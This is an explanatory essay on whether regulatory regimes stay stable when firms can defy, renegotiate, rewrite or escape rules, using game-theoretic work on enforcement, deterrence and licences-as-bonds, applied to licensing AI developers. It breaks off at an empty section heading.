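# The stability of regulation when the regulated can defy or rewrite the rules

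## What is the difference between rules that are given and rules that the players keep up?

When a government regulates firms, it sets rules for what they must or must not do, checks on them, and penalises those that fall short. Much of the analysis of regulation takes the exogenous-rule view, which treats the rules as fixed constraints. The analyst writes down an emission limit or a licence condition, assumes that firms obey it, and works out what they will build and charge. On the endogenous-rule view, a rule lasts only while enough firms and officials find it worth upholding, because firms can break it, bargain over it, lobby for a different one or move out of its reach, and officials can decide not to enforce it. The choice between the two views matters for any plan to license the companies that train the most capable AI models, or to make them submit those models to tests, because a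 plan that would work well if companies complied can fail the first time one has a strong reason to get round it.

### Which side of the road

Both views borrow their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The term "game form" goes back to a proof about voting in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), which defined it as a game with no utilities attached to its outcomes. Miller's *Power in Game Forms* (2007) describes it as a function that takes one strategy for each player and returns an outcome, without including the players' preferences among outcomes. Shepsle's *Rational Choice Institutionalism* (2005) gives a fuller definition, in which a game form specifies the actors, the moves open to each, the order in which they move, what they know when they move, and the result of every combination of moves.

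Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to his own left or his own right. The whole game form fits in a small table.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | They pass | They collide |
| First driver keeps right | They collide | They pass |

Adding preferences turns the game form into a game. Both drivers want to pass, so a pass scores 1 for each and a collision scores 0. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no player gains by departing alone. If both keep right or both keep left, a driver who switches alone falls from 1 to 0, so both patterns are equilibria. In the two collision cells, either driver would do better by switching alone, so neither cell is an equilibrium. The scores don't favour left or right, so custom or a statute has to settle which side drivers keep to.

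A law that tells drivers to keep right can be modeled in two ways. The analyst can delete "keep left" from the list of moves, so that drivers keep right because the model offers them nothing else. Or the analyst can leave "keep left" on the list and observe that nobody wants to choose it while the oncoming traffic keeps right. Both models predict the same traffic under this law, but they make different predictions about a law that Greif and Kingston (2011) use as a test in *Institutions*, which requires women to drive on the right and men on the left. The first model predicts that everyone will comply, while the second predicts that the law will fail, because the expectations it creates about other drivers give nobody a reason to comply.

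The driving example makes rules look too effective, though, because nobody gains by driving on the wrong side. A speed limit is closer to regulation, since a driver can gain from speeding even when everyone else obeys. In Greif and Kingston's account, the legal limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles per hour, and drivers widely ignore it. Police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) explains why: fining everyone who is slightly over the limit would be pointless for the police, drivers know this, and traffic settles at an effective limit of about 75. The posted limit still signals roughly what the police expect, but drivers respond to what they think the officer will do. Why the officer enforces even the effective limit is a separate problem.

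### North's rules of the game, and three gaps

The economic historian Douglass North gave the best-known statement of the view that institutions are rules. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, he defines institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". He includes formal rules such as statutes and constitutions, informal constraints such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. He treats organisations, such as firms, parties and regulatory agencies, as the players.

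In game-theoretic terms, North's institution is a game form. The analyst takes it as given, adds the players' preferences and looks for the equilibrium. Shepsle had worked this way himself since the 1970s, and the approach has proved useful. In one standard result, two candidates each pick a position on a line and then face a majority vote. If they care only about winning, and each voter prefers positions nearer his own, both candidates choose the median voter's position.

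Three decades later, Shepsle (2010), in *The Rules of the Game*, listed what the approach leaves out. It explains little about where rules come from, because the analysis starts once they exist. It also doesn't explain how long they last, because it treats them as outside the game, so nothing that happens in the game can weaken them. Finally, it tacitly assumes obedience, since players choose at each point from a fixed set of actions that doesn't include breaking the rules. In Shepsle's example, a US Senate majority leader could never even think of announcing that a standing rule no longer binds the chamber.

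This description is a little unfair to North, as Shepsle partly admits in a footnote. In North's essay, entrepreneurs weigh the gains from working within the existing framework against the gains from spending resources to alter it, which is a fair description of lobbying. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) went further, arguing that people with the bargaining power to make formal rules make them to serve their own interests. He also treated enforcement as costly and imperfect. North therefore had an account of where rules come from and why they change. But as Greif and Kingston point out, work of this kind treats enforcement as a given cost, without explaining what motivates the people who enforce the rules or the people who comply.

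### Rules as an equilibrium of a wider game

The alternative goes back to two other theorists. The economist Andrew Schotter, in *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions*, treated institutions as regularities of behaviour that people tacitly create to solve recurring problems. The political scientist Randall Calvert put it more starkly in a 1995 essay that Shepsle quotes, writing that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", only people acting sensibly given what they expect from one another. When those expectations become clear, specific and long-lived, we give them a name such as "the Senate".

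Shepsle explains the idea with the baseball of his childhood. The children started with the official rules and added their own. If a ball rolled into the creek beside the field, the runner could advance one extra base. But on some days the boy who had brought the bat and ball wanted a creek ball to count as a home run, and he could take his equipment home if the others refused. The one-base rule therefore lasted only as long as he accepted it.

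On this view there are two games, one inside the other. In the inner game, people act under the rules. In the outer game, which Shepsle calls the primal environment, they choose the rules and decide whether to keep them up. For a licence condition, the inner game covers how much testing a firm does and what it charges. The outer game covers whether the firm respects the condition at all, whether the regulator acts if it does not, and whether the legislature leaves the statute alone. A prediction about the inner game is of little use if the outer game is not in equilibrium. The outer equilibrium also includes what people expect to happen if the rules are broken. Greif and Kingston point out that if a firm complies because it fears losing its licence, the threat has to be credible, even though nobody in a well-behaved industry ever sees it carried out.

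### How rules give way

Shepsle sorts departures from rules into four kinds, taking most of his examples from American politics. The first follows a shock in the wider environment that removes people's reasons for keeping the rules. A whole regime may then collapse, peacefully, as with the Articles of Confederation that preceded the US Constitution, or violently, as in revolutionary France. The second is amendment through a procedure that the designers included because they knew they could not foresee everything, such as Article V of the US Constitution. The third is temporary suspension, as with emergency powers and escape clauses in treaties, which also follows a procedure, but everyone expects a return to normal afterwards. The fourth is outright breach, such as the American South's "massive resistance" to the Supreme Court's orders to integrate public schools. Shepsle adds that a community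 may have the means to punish a breach but lack the will.

The list mixes a cause with three methods. A shock gives people a reason to depart from a rule, which they may do by amending, suspending or breaking it. The methods also overlap, as they did in the House of Representatives in 1890.

The Republicans held a slim majority in that House, but attendance was poor, and they could not by themselves supply a quorum, the minimum number of members the House needs to do business. The Democrats exploited this by demanding roll calls and then sitting silently in their seats when the clerk read out their names. Too few members had then answered to make a quorum, and the Democrats could demand another call.

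The Speaker, Thomas Brackett Reed of Maine, made his first move on January 21. He declared a motion to adjourn defeated on a voice vote. Richard Bland, a Democrat from Missouri, asked for a count, which members could ordinarily expect. Reed refused because he judged that Bland only wanted to waste time. From then on, he asked members who stood up why they wanted to speak, and ignored those whose purpose he thought obstructive.

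The larger breach came on January 30, in a vote on whether to take up a disputed election. Members voted 161 to 2 in favour, while 165 Democrats sat in the room without voting. The 163 votes fell short of a quorum, but the 328 members present were enough for one. The Democrats made their usual objection that there was no quorum. Reed told the sergeant-at-arms to lock the doors, told the clerk to record the silent members as present, and announced that the motion had carried. When one member protested, Reed reportedly replied that insisting on his absence would be evidence of his presence. A Democrat appealed against the ruling, and the Republicans tabled the appeal, which killed it. Reed then said that he would no longer entertain quorum calls meant only to delay, even where the rules allowed them. On February 14 the House wrote his new practices into its standing rules.

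No standing rule supported Reed on January 30, but he needed only a majority willing to table the appeal, and he had one. The old practice of counting only members who answered had survived while it did the majority little harm. Once the minority used it to block all business, the majority stopped upholding it. In mid-February, two weeks after the breach, the House formally amended its rules to allow what Reed had done. It may not have been a breach, however. Mary Parker Follett, whose 1902 history of the speakership is Shepsle's source, defended Reed with precedents from earlier Speakers, state legislatures and the House of Commons. People who defy a rule often argue that they are only reading it correctly, and sometimes their argument is reasonable.

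The Senate went through the same sequence in the 1970s. In 1977 two senators were blocking a natural gas bill with hundreds of amendments. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, could have proposed a rule against the tactic, but he would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to end debate on the proposal, and would then have faced the same tactic again. Partly because changing the rules lawfully was so hard, he broke them instead. He arranged for the Vice President, who was presiding, to throw out defective amendments without waiting for a member to object, which the rules did not permit, and Byrd called up the next amendment before anyone could appeal. The Senate formally changed its rules in 1979, capping such delay at a hundred hours.

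Shepsle picked these episodes because someone broke the rules in them, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They also concern bodies that write their own rules, and no firm officially does that. A firm that wants a majority like Reed's must find it among legislators, judges or the regulator's own staff.

### Small breaches, and a defence of taking rules as given

Shepsle thinks a rule can be broken without being weakened, because a breach is narrower in scope than a revision. A revision binds everyone in all later cases, and legislators do not know what those cases will be. A senator who would like to end one filibuster may want to mount one himself next year. Even if senators know that most of them would gain from a change, those who cannot tell whether they would be among the winners may vote against it. A breach covers one occasion and leaves the rule in place, so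 people who would never agree to repeal a rule will put up with an occasional violation of it.

His best example is the conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. The committee is supposed to stay between the two. Suppose both chambers have kept a farm subsidy low, and the committee's members, who mostly come from farming districts, set it higher than either version. Their text goes back to each chamber for a yes-or-no vote. Any member may object that the committee exceeded its powers, but a successful objection puts the entire bill at risk, so members let modest excesses through and would object only to a gross one. The rule still limits the committee, but somewhat loosely, and how loosely depends on how much the other members would lose by enforcing it.

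Shepsle's claim that small departures keep an institution intact is more an observation than a theorem. He writes that they "appear" to do so, and he gives no threshold beyond which they add up to the institution's collapse. He also thinks that letting a bare majority ratify a plain violation, as happened under Reed, does damage the idea that rules constrain anyone, unlike leaving a loophole in advance.

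Wallis (2019), in *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms*, raises another objection to the equilibrium view, which is that it struggles to explain rules that people agree on, seldom follow, and still care about. On the unionised building sites where he once worked as a labourer, union rules allowed only carpenters to drive nails. Labourers drove nails all the time, and nobody thought of it as a violation. Wallis calls many such rules default rules. No one actively enforces them, but a party can invoke them when an arrangement breaks down, and this affects the bargain the parties strike in the meantime. If he is right, counting violations is a poor way to tell whether a regulation still has any effect.

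Shepsle also raises an objection to his own side, which he credits to the political scientist William Riker, that the outer game may have no equilibrium. A majority can prefer policy A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each set of rules reliably produces one of these policies, majority preferences over the rules form the same cycle, and some majority always wants to replace whatever rules are in force. Real legislatures are more stable than this argument implies, though less stable than the exogenous view implies. Shepsle doesn't explain why, beyond suggesting that some theory of friction might.

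The exogenous view is still useful, and Shepsle defends it as a starting point. To choose between two sets of rules, people need to know what each would lead to, which means holding each set fixed and solving the game under it. A company deciding whether to fight a licensing law, for example, must first estimate how it would fare under the law. Greif and Kingston also treat the two approaches as complements. The mistake is to stop after solving the game under fixed rules and treat the result as a forecast.

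### The terms as they apply to regulation

Under a licensing regime, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can withdraw its permission. Mandatory evaluation legally requires a firm to test a product, whether or not the result decides if the firm may release it. The two can be combined, but a firm that only has to test may release a product that tests badly without breaking any rule.

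A regime is stable if firms keep following its requirements, and officials keep enforcing them, after some actors have broken them or tried to change them. A stable regime can have violations, as the highway does, and it can be a bad regime. We can't yet tell whether a law is stable if no one has had much reason to resist it.

Suppose a licence requires an AI developer to wait for the results of outside tests before releasing a model, and a competitor is about to release first. The developer has four ways to escape the wait. Defiance means breaking a rule that remains in force, here by releasing the model openly or passing it off as a minor update. Renegotiation means making a deal with the regulator after a breach or a change of circumstances, perhaps for a shorter test or a smaller fine. Rewriting means changing the rule for everybody, through legislation, lobbying, litigation or involvement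 in the drafting. Exit means being outside the regime's reach, by withdrawing, moving abroad or never having joined.

Defiance, renegotiation, rewriting and exit leave the regulator in different positions. If a firm defies a rule, the regulator can respond to the violation, and everyone can see whether it does. If a firm renegotiates, the general rule stands, but other firms learn that its terms are open to discussion. If a firm gets the rule rewritten, its conduct becomes lawful and the regulator has nothing to punish. If a firm exits, the rule is unchanged but covers fewer firms.

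Defiance corresponds to what Shepsle calls outright breach, and rewriting often runs through the built-in amendment procedures he describes. Renegotiation is closest to temporary suspension, except that the parties may improvise it without a set procedure. Exit is missing from his list, perhaps because members of Congress gain nothing by leaving. The boy with the bat could leave, and he got his home-run rule without leaving.

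## What makes enforcers enforce a written rule?

A police officer who sees a speeding car can chase it or let it go. The law requires him to act, but he may be tired, or the driver may offer him a bribe. His sergeant can discipline him for failing to stop the driver, but the sergeant also needs a reason to act, as does the captain above him. Any explanation of why one person enforces a rule seems to involve a second person, whose behaviour also needs explaining. Enforcing a licensing law involves the same kind of chain, from the inspector to the head of the agency, the minister and the courts.

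### Guards who watch guards

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem of who guards the guards to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards were no more trustworthy. Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every feasible move, legal or illegal, with its actual consequences. He disagrees with economists who hold that an equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by departing from it alone. He replies that this is true only among the legal moves. A bidder at an auction may have no better bid to make and still gain by bribing the auctioneer.

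In his terms, enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He finds it too strong to require this for every player regardless of what the others do, because a normally law-abiding person may have no reason to obey the law when everyone else is breaking it.

Hurwicz doesn't think the regress is fatal, since officials do enforce many rules, and he suggests several ways it can end. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some guards, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have the power to discipline those below them. Where supervisors are elected, voters concerned for their own safety can remove them for tolerating corruption. Ambition can also motivate enforcement. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a percentage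 to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, advanced their own careers by setting up a sting and prosecuting the corrupt members.

Hurwicz also describes guards who watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three guards are enough, with nobody at the top. His argument requires that watching a guard keeps him honest, which is a strong assumption. People in the bribed agency also watched one another, but they split the money. A circle of guards can sustain either enforcement or corruption, depending on what each guard expects the others to do if he steps out of line.

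### Words on paper

Those expectations are central to the economist Basu's *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), which begins with an entrepreneur thinking of opening a coal mine. She goes ahead if the revenue exceeds the cost. Traditional law and economics treats a law as an expected fine added to that cost, so if the mine would earn 10 and cost 7, an expected fine of 4 stops it. This calculation ignores the fact that an inspector has to turn up, a court has to convict and somebody has to collect the money, and they don't always do what the law envisages. By Basu's figures, 54% of the grain in India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidised food, went astray in 2004–05, and about 44% still did three years later. Basu finds it more puzzling that so many laws work at all.

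Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) state the argument carefully in *Laws and Authority*. They wrote the first version in 1998, before they knew of Basu's work. The argument has five premises.

1. Everyone plays a single universal game, the "Game of Life", in which a player's strategy covers everything he is physically able to do in every circumstance.
2. Passing a law does not alter what anyone is physically able to do.
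3. It does not alter what follows from any combination of actions. If enough strong people try to lock a man in a cell, he ends up in the cell, whatever the statute book says.
4. It gives nobody new information about the world.
5. People care only about physical outcomes, so an outcome is worth the same to them with the law or without it.

The actions people can take, the consequences of those actions, what people know and their payoffs together determine which patterns of behaviour are equilibria. A law that changes none of these leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. It can still move people from one equilibrium to another by changing what they expect of each other, but it can't make an unstable pattern stable. In game theory, such a law is cheap talk, a message that doesn't itself change payoffs or commit anyone.

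Suppose a law requires people to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. They pay because they expect the tax office to take them to court, the judge to sentence them and the jailer to lock them up if they don't. The judge and the jailer do their part because they expect others to reprimand, dismiss or jail them if they refuse, so Hurwicz's chain of guards forms a circle. If everyone behaved this way without the law, nobody would gain by deviating alone, so the behaviour is an equilibrium even without the law. The same reasoning applies when a frail Mafia don orders a subordinate to kill an informer. The subordinate isn't afraid of the don, but he expects other members to kill him if he refuses, and they expect the same for themselves. Mailath and colleagues therefore define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says.

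They support the argument with cases in which practice differed from the written law. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Americans of Japanese descent and took their property despite the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the courts allowed it. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there kept applying Mexican law for a long time, although it was no longer in force. In Connecticut, shops openly sold contraceptives despite a state law prohibiting them.

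The Connecticut case is a little less clear-cut than they suggest. The Supreme Court struck down the law in a case that began when the state prosecuted and fined two people who ran a birth-control clinic. Nearly everyone ignored the law, but officials could still use it if they wanted to, much like the default rules Wallis describes.

### What an announcement can change

The fifth premise is false for many people, as Mailath and colleagues admit, because a law can make someone feel guilty about an act that didn't trouble him before. They set this aside to study the traditional case, but it matters for the regress, because an inspector who would be ashamed to take a bribe is one of Hurwicz's intervenors and doesn't need to be threatened with punishment by a superior.

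The fourth premise fails whenever the lawmaker knows something that the public doesn't. Mailath and colleagues show what follows in a model of speeding. A driver who speeds avoids the nuisance of driving slowly, which is worth 1, but expects to lose 2x in penalties, where x is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The expected penalty rises with x because a speeder is easier to catch when few others speed. Speeding is worthwhile if 1 − 2x is positive, which means fewer than half of drivers obey. Universal obedience and universal speeding are therefore both equilibria.

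They then add reckless drivers, who gain 3 from speeding and therefore speed whatever the others do. Reckless drivers make up one-third of the population in a good state of the world and two-thirds in a bad one, and the good state has a probability of one-quarter. A driver knows only whether he himself is prudent or reckless. If he's prudent, that is some evidence for the good state, and by Bayes' rule he raises its probability to 2/5. Even if all the other prudent drivers obey, he expects the share of obedient drivers to be

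2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15,

which is just under half. So he speeds, and the only equilibrium is that everybody does.

A court that can tell the two states apart can change this by announcing a speed limit only in the good state. Prudent drivers then learn from the announcement that two-thirds of drivers are like them, which makes obeying worthwhile for them. The announcement produces an outcome that wasn't previously an equilibrium, even though the penalties are the same.

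The court can also destroy its own authority. If safety is valuable enough, the court will be tempted to announce a limit in the bad state too, and prudent drivers will obey the first time. But only a third of drivers will slow down, everyone will see this, and in the model no one will follow the court again. Mailath and colleagues calculate that the court will resist the temptation if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. (They count universal speeding as worth 0 to a prudent driver, but their own formula gives 1. Correcting this lowers the threshold somewhat.) A regulator that issues a rule most firms will ignore may therefore weaken its later rules too. The model probably exaggerates the damage, since it assumes that one public failure destroys the court's authority permanently.

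### Rules in equilibrium

A public signal can change behaviour even when it carries no information about the world. Hindriks and Guala illustrate this with two people who want to use the same piece of land. The first number in each cell is the first person's payoff.

| | Second person uses it | Second person stays off |
|---|---|---|
| First person uses it | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| First person stays off | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

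If both use the land, they fight. In each of two equilibria, one person uses it and the other stays off, but each person prefers a different equilibrium. Suppose they adopt the rule that whoever arrives first uses the land. They no longer fight, and if each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. No pair of fixed moves gives both of them that much. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their moves on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it.

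Hindriks and Guala use the example to argue that a theory of institutions needs both rules and equilibria. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and ten ministers proposed repealing it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. A theory that defines institutions as rules can't explain why people ignore this one and follow others. Defining them as equilibria would also include the behavior of male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight. The first to arrive nearly always keeps the patch after a brief skirmish, which is the same equilibrium as that of the two people with the land. People, unlike butterflies, can decide to use a different signal, because they can put a rule into words and then change the words. Hindriks and Guala therefore define an institution as a rule in equilibrium, meaning that it specifies what people should do in given circumstances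 and that they have reason to do it as long as the others do.

The combined account fits an experiment in McAdams and Nadler's *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, which used the same type of hawk-dove game. The players' interests conflicted, but when a third party's message drew attention to one equilibrium, they tended to end up there, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had picked the message. This is good evidence that words can coordinate people without any sanction, at least in a laboratory. The coordinating effect of real laws is harder to isolate because they usually come with penalties and moral approval. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which reports further experiments, describes this effect as exceedingly difficult to test in the field.

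In small models, then, a law can bring about outcomes that weren't possible equilibria before it. Mailath and colleagues can reply, at least where the law is only a signal, that someone could always have announced the first-come rule, so the equilibria of the universal game already included the outcome it produces. This preserves their conclusion but makes it hard to apply, because nobody can write down the universal game and check whether a proposed law matches one of its equilibria. The argument is more useful as a test for anyone drafting a law. For each penalty, the drafter should be able to name who will impose it and explain why that person would prefer to.

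### Where to stop asking

The economist Field (1981) doubts that anyone can fully answer such questions. He criticised attempts to explain legal rules and institutions by economic causes alone, including work by Richard Posner and by North and Robert Paul Thomas. He argues that any model has to take at least some rules as given, along with people's tastes, technology and starting resources.

The speeding model supports his point. It includes the term 2x on the assumption that somebody catches and penalizes speeders, but it contains no police officers. Mailath and colleagues make a similar observation about the prisoner's dilemma, where the jail terms depend on judges and jailers who are not in the model. They accept that practically every application of game theory leaves out most players.

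Others treat the limit as a practical one. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, agree that analysts always take some human constructions as given, such as language and money, but say they do so partly for convenience and that many of these constructions can be explained in a separate analysis. Either way, an analyst has to decide where to stop explaining. An account of how a licensing law is enforced stops too early if it ends with the inspector when a minister can call the inspector off.

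### Private punishers and private informers

Hadfield and Weingast ask how law could work if no central authority imposed penalties and people were not inclined to obey rules just because they were law. Ordinary people would then have to punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them or by damaging their reputations.

Suppose a seller gains 3 by delivering bad goods and loses 2 for each customer who stops buying from her. She profits from cheating unless at least two customers leave. Customers also lose something by leaving, so none wants to leave alone. Even two customers willing to leave may disagree about whether the goods were bad enough to count as cheating.

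In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution resolves the disagreement by publicly classifying conduct as wrongful or acceptable. Each customer can then expect the other to stop buying when the institution declares a wrong, and that expectation deters the seller. But customers will take part only if the classification protects their own interests often enough to make up for what they lose by punishing wrongs done to others. Hadfield and Weingast argue that law tends to be public, general and stable because people can't coordinate on a classification they can't predict.

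A finding that an AI developer had broken its licence could work this way if customers, insurers and cloud providers each cut ties when they heard of it. But cutting ties also hurts those who do it, so a customer whose business runs on the developer's model may leave the punishing to others.

Private citizens also supply information to official enforcers. Acemoglu and Jackson model this in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). Each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a partner at random. People do better when their behaviour is close to their partner's, and worse when others cause more harm. The law caps the behaviour, and anyone caught above the cap pays a fine and has to come down to it. Detection depends partly on reports from partners. A law-abiding person has a reason to report a partner who is above the cap, because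 doing so brings the partner's behaviour closer to her own.

If a law sets a cap far below what most people do, many of them break it, and few law-abiding people are left to report the rest. The risk of detection then falls, so more people break the law. A strict law can therefore backfire, while tightening the law in smaller steps may succeed, because each step leaves enough law-abiding people to report the others. This matters most where outsiders can't observe the breach, for instance when only a company's own engineers know that it skipped a safety test. If skipping the test is normal across the industry, few people may report violations of a law against it.

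### Slow decay

Greif and Laitin explain how an institution can change from within, even though an equilibrium would seem to last until something outside disturbs it. The usual model has parameters, which come from outside, and variables, which the players determine. Greif and Laitin add quasi-parameters, which are conditions that help to hold an institution in place and look fixed at any one time, but that the institution itself gradually alters.

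An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects widen the range of conditions under which people would maintain it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. A self-reinforcing institution can become more secure even as it works less well. Greif and Laitin use public pensions as an example of self-reinforcement. Pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children who will support them in old age. The population therefore ages, which lowers the expected return from the scheme but increases its political support, because there are more old people to vote for it.

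Greif and Laitin discuss the political scientist Jonah Levy's account of France, where the process ran the other way. As the French state took more control of the economy, it bypassed local business associations and eventually undermined them. When the left wanted to revive the economy from the bottom up in the 1980s, the state could find no organised business partners.

Greif and Laitin add that self-undermining need not show in anyone's behaviour until it reaches a critical level. In the speeding model, for example, suppose everyone knows that two-thirds of drivers are prudent, and all the prudent drivers obey. Each of them expects speeding to bring a gain of 1 and penalties of 2 × 2/3, or 4/3. Now suppose years of safe roads encourage people to buy faster cars, and a prudent driver's gain from speeding rises gradually from 1 to 1.3. Two-thirds of drivers still obey. Once the gain passes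 4/3, every prudent driver does better by speeding, and obedience falls from two-thirds to zero.

A licensing law could fail in the same way. If it prevents accidents for ten years, legislators may see less reason to pay for inspectors. Firms may keep complying through several rounds of cuts to inspection, until one cut makes evasion worthwhile.

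## When does a firm comply with a rule it could break?

A firm that can break a rule compares what it would gain with what it might lose. The economist Gary Becker gave this comparison its standard form in 1968. In the summary that opens *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, people commit crimes when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which depends on how likely they think apprehension is and on the size of the sanction. If a breach is worth g, the authority detects it with probability p, and the penalty is F, the firm complies when

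p × F ≥ g.

Suppose an AI developer gains $100 million by releasing a model without the tests its licence requires. If the regulator detects one breach in five, the fine must be at least $500 million to deter the developer.

The formula lets a regulator offset a lower chance of detection with a heavier penalty. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) restates Becker's conclusion that fines should be as high as possible, because detection costs money and an authority can always save by inspecting less and fining more. Taken literally, this means that a single inspector could police a whole industry if the fine were large enough.

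In practice fines have limits. If a developer gains 100 from a breach and the statute caps the fine at 200, the regulator has to detect at least half of all breaches to deter it. If the cap is 80, the developer comes out 20 ahead even when detection is certain. Limited assets have the same effect as a cap, because a firm can't pay more than it has. A start-up with 80 in the bank loses 80 whether the fine is 80 or 500.

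Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, give the US tax authority as an example of weak enforcement, with few audits and low penalties. It can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, and its penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20% of the unpaid tax. If audits were random, someone who underpaid by 100 would have at most a 1% chance of paying 120, an expected cost of at most 1.2. By Becker's condition, almost everyone should cheat, at least on income that nobody else reports to the tax office.

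### The licence as a bond

A licence gives the firm something else to lose. Suppose a licensed firm makes a profit of 50 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today. If the regulator catches it in a breach this year and withdraws the licence for good, the firm loses all its profits from next year on:

0.9 × 50 + 0.9² × 50 + 0.9³ × 50 + … = (0.9 × 50) / (1 − 0.9) = 450.

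The licence works like a bond, a deposit that the firm forfeits if it misbehaves. Even with no fine, the firm complies if p × 450 is at least the 100 it would gain from a breach, which means p must be at least about 0.22. The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to breach every year until the regulator catches it. Such a firm collects 150 a year while it survives, which is worth 150 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p)) in total. This is more than the 500 from complying for ever only if p is below about 0.22.

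A licence can also deter a firm that has little money. The start-up with 80 in the bank may still have 450 in future profits to lose. But those profits depend on circumstances that the regulator doesn't fully control.

| Change to the example | Future at stake | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 0.22 |
| Licensed profit falls to 25 a year | 225 | 0.44 |
| Discount factor falls to 0.7 | 117 | 0.86 |
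| The firm keeps its licence for five more years while it appeals | 266 | 0.38 |
| The firm could earn 40 a year without the licence | 90 | No rate is enough |
| The gain from the breach rises to 500 | 450 | No rate is enough |

Competition reduces licensed profits, so a regulator that relies on the bond has a somewhat uncomfortable incentive to keep licences scarce. The discount factor falls if a firm is close to bankruptcy or expects a rival to make its product worthless. The gain from breaking the rule rises if being first to release would win the firm a market. A developer that is losing a race may meet all these conditions, in which case the bond does very little to deter it. The calculation also assumes that the authority will withdraw the licence when it detects a violation. If a firm thinks the chance of this is only one-half, the detection rate must be twice as high to make it comply.

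### Ten firms and two investigations

A regulator has a fixed staff, so its chance of catching any one firm depends on how many others are breaking the rule, rather than being fixed. Suppose there are ten firms like the one above, and the regulator can carry out two investigations a year. It learns from tips and public releases which firms have probably breached, so it investigates only those, and each investigation is certain to find the breach. If more than two firms breach, it picks two of them at random. When a firm loses its licence, a new firm takes its place, so there are always ten.

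| Firms in breach | Expected loss for each, two investigations | Expected loss for each, three investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 180 | 270 |
| 8 | 112.5 | 169 |
| 9 | 100 | 150 |
| 10 | 90 | 135 |

In the column for two investigations, a firm that breaches while the other nine comply gains 100 and is certain to lose 450, so it complies as well. If the other nine breach, it gains 100 and expects to lose only 90, so it breaches too. Full compliance and full defiance are therefore both equilibria. With three investigations, the expected loss is above 100 however many firms breach, so full compliance is the only equilibrium. With the larger staff, no firm loses its licence, whereas two lose theirs every year under full defiance with two investigations.

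The firms would prefer the bad equilibrium. A firm that breaches every year, with a one-in-five chance of losing its licence each time, can expect to make about 536 in present value, compared with 500 if everyone complies. So an industry that could coordinate would have some reason to choose defiance.

In this example, though, full defiance is fragile. If two firms comply for reasons of their own, the other eight each expect to lose 112.5 by defying the rule, so they do better to comply too. With only one investigation a year, six firms would have to comply before the other four did.

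The result depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator can tell which firms to investigate. If it chose firms at random, two investigations would give each firm a detection rate of 0.2, whatever the others did, and all ten would breach. The result also depends on how reliably investigations find breaches. If each one finds only 70% of breaches, three investigations give a detection rate of 0.21 when every firm breaches, and full defiance is again an equilibrium.

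Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, called this feedback enforcement swamping. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005) compares offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers. His blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) gives a two-person example. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a penalty of $15, and the authority can punish only one violation per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50. Al moves first and violates, knowing that Bob will then prefer to violate too, and the round ends with two violations and one punishment. If the authority could punish both, neither would violate and it would punish nobody. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer 2009) develops the general argument that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment by tipping a group from high to low violation.

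Bond and Hagerty get multiple equilibria from the same constraint. Agencies can't hire inspectors at short notice, so their staff is fixed before anyone decides whether to offend. Bond and Hagerty then ask whether a moderate offence should carry the maximum penalty. If it does, offenders may as well commit the severe offence. A milder penalty draws some of them away from the severe offence, but it also tempts people who would otherwise comply. In the high-crime equilibrium those people aren't complying anyway, and Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction in the penalty for the moderate offence always helps. In the low-crime equilibrium a reduction often does harm. So a law that withdraws a licence for late paperwork as well as for skipped safety tests may suit an industry that mostly complies but backfire in one that doesn't.

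### Announcing who comes first

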